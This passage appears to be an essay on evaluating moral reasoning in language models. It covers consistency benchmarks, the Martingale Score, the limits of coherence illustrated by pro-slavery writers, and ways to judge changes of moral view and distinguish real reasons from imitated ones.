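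Even a program that plays chess far better than any person can fail such a check. Fluri and colleagues rotated or mirrored positions in ways that make no difference to the game, and Leela Chess Zero changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69% in the worst cases they show. Failures that large were very rare. GPT-4 was much less consistent when it forecast real events. The table shows how often its answers strongly violated three rules, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one instructing it to answer the opposite question at the same time.

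| Rule | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with the opposite question |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Answers obey Bayes' rule, P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The new prompt nearly eliminated the violations it targeted, but the violation rates for rewording and Bayes' rule went up. With only 104 questions for rewording and 51 sets for Bayes' rule, those increases could be chance, but there is no sign that the improvement extended to these tests. The Bayes' rule figures are high partly because Fluri and colleagues take the square root of the gap between the two sides of the equation, so a gap of just 0.04 counts as a strong violation.

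Their test of bail decisions comes closer to morality. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects, along with altered versions that were clearly better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's record had been worse. We can tell that something is wrong there without knowing who should get bail. But the rule that a worse record should never help a suspect is itself a judgement about bail. Hardly anyone would dispute that rule, but many rules for moral questions are easier to dispute.

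### Deciding which cases are alike

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), van Nuenen and Sachdeva edited 2,939 personal conflicts from Reddit and asked four models who was at fault. Small edits, such as changing the weather or adding an irrelevant sentence, changed 7.5% of the verdicts. That is about what one would expect without any edits, since 4–13% of verdicts changed when the models got the same story again. Retelling the story from another point of view or without the forum's usual phrases changed 24.3%. Some of those changes may be defensible, because a reader can wonder what a first-person narrator has left out.

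A harder case is whether starting something is morally the same as failing to stop it. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) has 218 scenarios, each written in two versions. In one scenario, a friend could put a badly injured deer out of its misery. In the first version, the question is whether to have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop them. Answering no both times means the deer lives in the first version and dies in the second. The researchers call this omission bias, and they can score it without knowing whether the deer should die.

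Among eight models, the rate of double refusals ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% for Gemma 3 12B. Llama 3.1 70B was more consistent than Gemini, however, because Gemini chose to act in both versions of 22.7% of the scenarios. Llama favoured the same outcome in both versions 84.4% of the time, compared with 71.0% for Gemini. Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios that divided a panel of AI personas with different ethical theories, so these rates are not typical of moral questions in general. The average rate of double refusals was 30% on the scenarios they kept and about 12% on those they left out.

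Someone might reasonably answer no twice because they think it's wrong to order a killing and also wrong to interfere when a friend has made a reasonable decision. Many philosophers think the difference between acting and allowing matters at least sometimes. The benchmark's answer key contains no verdicts, but its scoring rule favors one side of that dispute. The test with the dog and the pig avoids this problem by using only features that the system has called irrelevant. However, a system can then avoid failing by calling more features relevant.

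### Rankings and principles

Testing comparisons for consistency takes fewer assumptions, because almost anyone who weighs wrongs against each other should be able to rank them. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) found that DeepSeek, GPT-4o and some other models chose tradition over conformity 70% of the time and conformity over stimulation 80% of the time, but split evenly between tradition and stimulation.

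The most detailed test of this kind is by Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They had five models compare seven kinds of wrong, such as physical cruelty and disloyalty, two at a time and choose the worse in each pair. Each model made 12 sets of these choices, one for each combination of six levels of severity and two orders of presentation. Of the 60 sets, 36 fitted a single ranking, meaning that the model gave every choice predicted by the ranking a probability of at least one half. Only 8 sets met a threshold of nine-tenths, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2.

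The figure of 36 is far above what chance would produce. Seven items make 21 pairs, and if a coin toss decided each pair, fewer than 1 set in 400 would fit any ranking. A more worrying result is that swapping the order of the two options changed the ranking, or the way the answers failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, physical harm went from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least bad in the model Grok's ranking. A system that always chose the first option could produce a perfectly consistent ranking if the wrongs always appeared in the same order.

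When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models seemed to have a stable ranking with physical harm at the top, but this apparent stability came from the averaging. The study recorded each model's first word, before any reasoning, and models that reason before answering may do better.

Models also have trouble applying their principles to cases. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a 2024 study by Nunes and colleagues in which GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 answered one questionnaire about general values and another about concrete wrongs. The models' answers about values explained 1–10% of the variation in their answers about wrongs, compared with 17–38% for people. The figures for people are also low, so testers shouldn't expect a perfect match from anyone. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*,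 told three small models to follow a single ethical theory, turned their answers into logical statements and found contradiction rates of up to 78%. But the questions varied slightly in what was at stake, which may explain some of the contradictions.

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind studied the effects of training that makes a model more consistent. They rewarded a small model for arguing well about dilemmas from classic novels. After the training, swapping the order of the options changed its verdict on hard cases 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But when the model was given each side's account of a quarrel in turn, it still agreed with both narrators in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before. Its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The training therefore made the model's verdicts depend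 less on the order of the options, but it barely reduced a more important inconsistency, agreeing with both sides of a quarrel.

### The Martingale Score

A system's views can also change in a suspicious way while it thinks. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, built a measure for language models on the principle behind Hanson's third test, that a perfect reasoner's changes of mind are unpredictable. A second model reads the reasoning and rates how strongly it favours a claim at each point, from 0 to 1. The researchers then fit the line

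change in belief = *M* × starting belief + constant

to many questions, and the slope *M* is the score. At 0, the starting belief doesn't predict the change. At 0.1, a model that starts at 0.8 on one claim and 0.2 on another will typically end up 0.06 further apart on the two, because it drifts toward whatever it already favoured.

When models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts of events and 0.103 for contentious claims from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Telling the models to think critically made almost no difference overall. Among the forecasts, predictions were less accurate where the score was further from zero, which is good evidence that the score measures something harmful. Contentious moral claims have no known answers to check against, so the link to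 accuracy there is a reasonable guess.

The score can miss some faults. A system that never changes its mind gets a perfect 0. So does one whose reasoning makes it 10 points more favourable to every practice it considers, because the constant absorbs a uniform shift. A positive score can also come from a fault in the model's first answers, if they were too cautious. If a model begins at 60% on claims it has good reason to accept and at 40% on those it has good reason to reject, careful thought should move it away from 50%.

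### The coherent defender of slavery

A slaveholder whose views never changed would get a perfect Martingale Score, and could pass the other tests as well. The Virginian writer George Fitzhugh came fairly close to fitting this description in the 1850s. Other defenders of American slavery called liberty a right of all men but made an exception for black people. Fitzhugh rejected the right itself and argued that slavery would be good for white workers too, so a tester could swap the worker's race in his argument without changing its conclusion.

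Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Ethical Alignment* that an AI moral adviser can hardly improve people if it only helps them follow principles they already accept. Its designers could rule out some principles, such as making others suffer as much as possible, but deciding which ones to rule out already requires a moral view. A consistency test has the same limit, and adding more questions of the same kind won't remove it.

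One reply is that real defences of slavery relied heavily on factual claims, which a wider test can include. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes adjusting principles and verdicts until they fit each other and background theories, which should have largely independent evidence. Defenders of slavery often said that enslaved people were content. Many enslaved people ran away, which the physician Samuel Cartwright attributed in 1851 to a disease he had invented. Other defenders said that enslaved people couldn't learn, despite the laws against teaching them to read. An evaluator could count such special exceptions without first deciding whether slavery was wrong.

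*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) also provides some general evidence in favour of coherence, linking it to greater accuracy in language models both in theory and in experiments. But much depends on the verdicts a system starts with. Suppose ten verdicts must all agree because one principle covers them. The easiest way to remove a conflict is to change the odd one out, which corrects an error if the other nine are right but abandons the only right verdict if they are wrong. Coherence is therefore least reliable for errors that a whole society shares.

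Wider checks can also fail because they rely on the science of the day, and in the nineteenth century many scientists had theories of race that fitted slavery well. Some views don't depend on a false claim. A person who thinks that the interests of strangers don't count has made no factual mistake, so no discovery about strangers will refute them. Consistency tests would probably have caught many of slavery's defenders, but someone like Fitzhugh would have been much harder to catch.

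Tests of consistency can also penalise people who are improving. In 1791 Benjamin Banneker, a free black astronomer, wrote to Thomas Jefferson, who owned slaves, and quoted the Declaration of Independence, which Jefferson had written. Jefferson's views were less consistent than Fitzhugh's, and that inconsistency gave Banneker something to argue from.

A system that is revising its views can look confused on a consistency test. Suppose its 20 verdicts all fit a bad principle, and it then adopts a better principle that conflicts with 6 of them. Its count of violations rises from 0 to 6 when it improves, and falls only as it corrects the old verdicts. The count would also return to 0 if the system went back to the bad principle, so a tester should repeat the test and record whether the system changed its principle or its verdicts.

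### Three questions about a change

Several philosophers have argued that one can judge a change of view by how it came about, without a complete list of right answers. In *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline* (2000), Bernard Williams (not the Williams of the argument about moral catastrophe) called the history of a view vindicatory if people who held the earlier view would have had reason to recognise the change as an improvement. The history of science often passes this test. Einstein's theory explains why Newton's worked so well, and it explains observations that Newton's followers already knew were a problem. Williams thought the rise of liberalism generally fails the test, because defenders of the old monarchies didn't share the liberals' ideas of freedom and reason. He thought the liberals had not won an argument by standards both sides accepted, but he didn't think they should give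 up their values for that reason.

An evaluator could ask whether holders of the earlier view could have seen the change as an improvement by standards they already accepted. To score this, the evaluator would have the system write down its standards for a good argument before showing it the new argument. Graders would then check the new argument against that list. For a historical change, a language model trained only on texts from the period could write the list, though the list would reflect the limits of such models.

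In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, Charles Taylor looked for transitions that remove an error. In one of his examples, a man is unsure whether he loves a woman because he also resents her, and he has assumed that nobody can feel both. When he realises that people can, he understands himself better. He doesn't need an independent measure of love to know this, because he can see that he was confused before. Other transitions resolve a contradiction, or take account of something the person had been ignoring.

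An evaluator then needs to ask what error the change removed and whether going back would restore it. The system could make the best case for the change and for its reversal, and graders who don't know which one happened could score both. Returning to slavery, for example, would mean ignoring what enslaved people had said about it. For a change in customs about visiting second cousins, the two cases might be equally good.

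In *Moral Bias and Corrective Practices* (2015) and her other work on abolition, Elizabeth Anderson argues that power distorts moral thinking, since people with authority over others easily mistake what suits them for what is right. Private reflection seldom corrects this bias. Petitions, testimony and open resistance can do more, because they force powerful people to deal with claims they would prefer to ignore. This suggests a third question: **did the change come from correcting a bias or from acquiring one?** Graders could look at who benefited from the old view, whether the people it affected were heard, and whether people with nothing to gain from the change also changed their minds.

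Applied to three historical changes, the questions might give these results.

| Change | Acceptable by earlier standards | Removed an error | Corrected a bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolition of slavery | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Growth of the slave trade after 1650 | To many merchants, yes | No | No, profit added one |
| Fewer visits to second cousins | Unclear | No | No |

The first question isn't enough by itself because a change can satisfy bad standards, as the slave trade shows. Together, the questions separate abolition from the other two changes, which endpoint scoring can't do. These marks were easy to give in hindsight. An open dispute, such as the one over octopus farming, would be a much harder test.

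### Whether present values return

Someone has to decide what counts as an error or a bias, and that person will have present-day values. How much this matters depends on the kind of error. Present values have little influence on findings that people could already check in 1800, such as a contradiction or the number of deaths on slave ships.

It's harder to say whether someone was ignoring a relevant consideration. A secular grader may think that people removed an error when they stopped taking their morals from scripture, while a devout grader may think that they forgot about God. Both can give Taylor's kind of account, but they disagree about which direction is progress. It can also be hard to say what counts as a bias. Most people would agree that a slave trader's income biased his judgement, but a parent's preference for their own children could be a bias or a duty. Giving a hearing to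 those affected requires deciding who they are, and few people in 1800 would have included horses, which can't argue for their own inclusion.

Present values therefore still affect the scores, but less than in an answer key made of verdicts, because graders must name the error or bias and others can challenge their judgment. Benchmark makers could also report separate scores for factual errors, contradictions and neglected considerations, so that a reader who rejects the graders' views on neglected considerations could still use the other two scores. As with expert grading of reasoning, the graders' disagreements would be worth publishing.

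### Reasons and imitations of reasons

A modern system could do well on all three questions just because it has read many accounts of abolition. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026) describe this as the facsimile problem, in which a model may imitate reasoning without understanding, in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature*. They distinguish giving appropriate answers (moral performance) from giving them because of the considerations that matter (moral competence). A system asked why it changed its mind may produce an excellent explanation that had no part in the change. Graders working from a checklist might not notice, because mentioning a consideration is different from using it, as Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position*.

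Fresh questions help, since a model can't have memorised the answers. Haas and colleagues also want testers to vary the format of each question and to change both relevant and irrelevant details, according to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the roadmap's co-authors teaches. For example, deceiving one's husband or wife is usually wrong, and the day of the week doesn't change that, but doing it to plan a surprise party does. Testers need both kinds of change because a model that gives the same generic answer to everything would look perfectly stable if they changed only irrelevant details (*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, 2026).

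The same method can test the reasons for a change. Suppose a system says it turned against octopus farming because it learned that octopuses feel pain. The tester could describe 20 invented animals that people farm for food, identical except that 10 feel pain and 10 feel nothing, and ask about each one in a separate conversation. If the system condemns farming both kinds equally often, pain probably wasn't its reason. If it condemns farming 9 of the animals that feel pain and only 2 of the others, its explanation is much more believable. Nobody has written about whether farming these invented animals is wrong, so the system can't just repeat other people's opinions about it.
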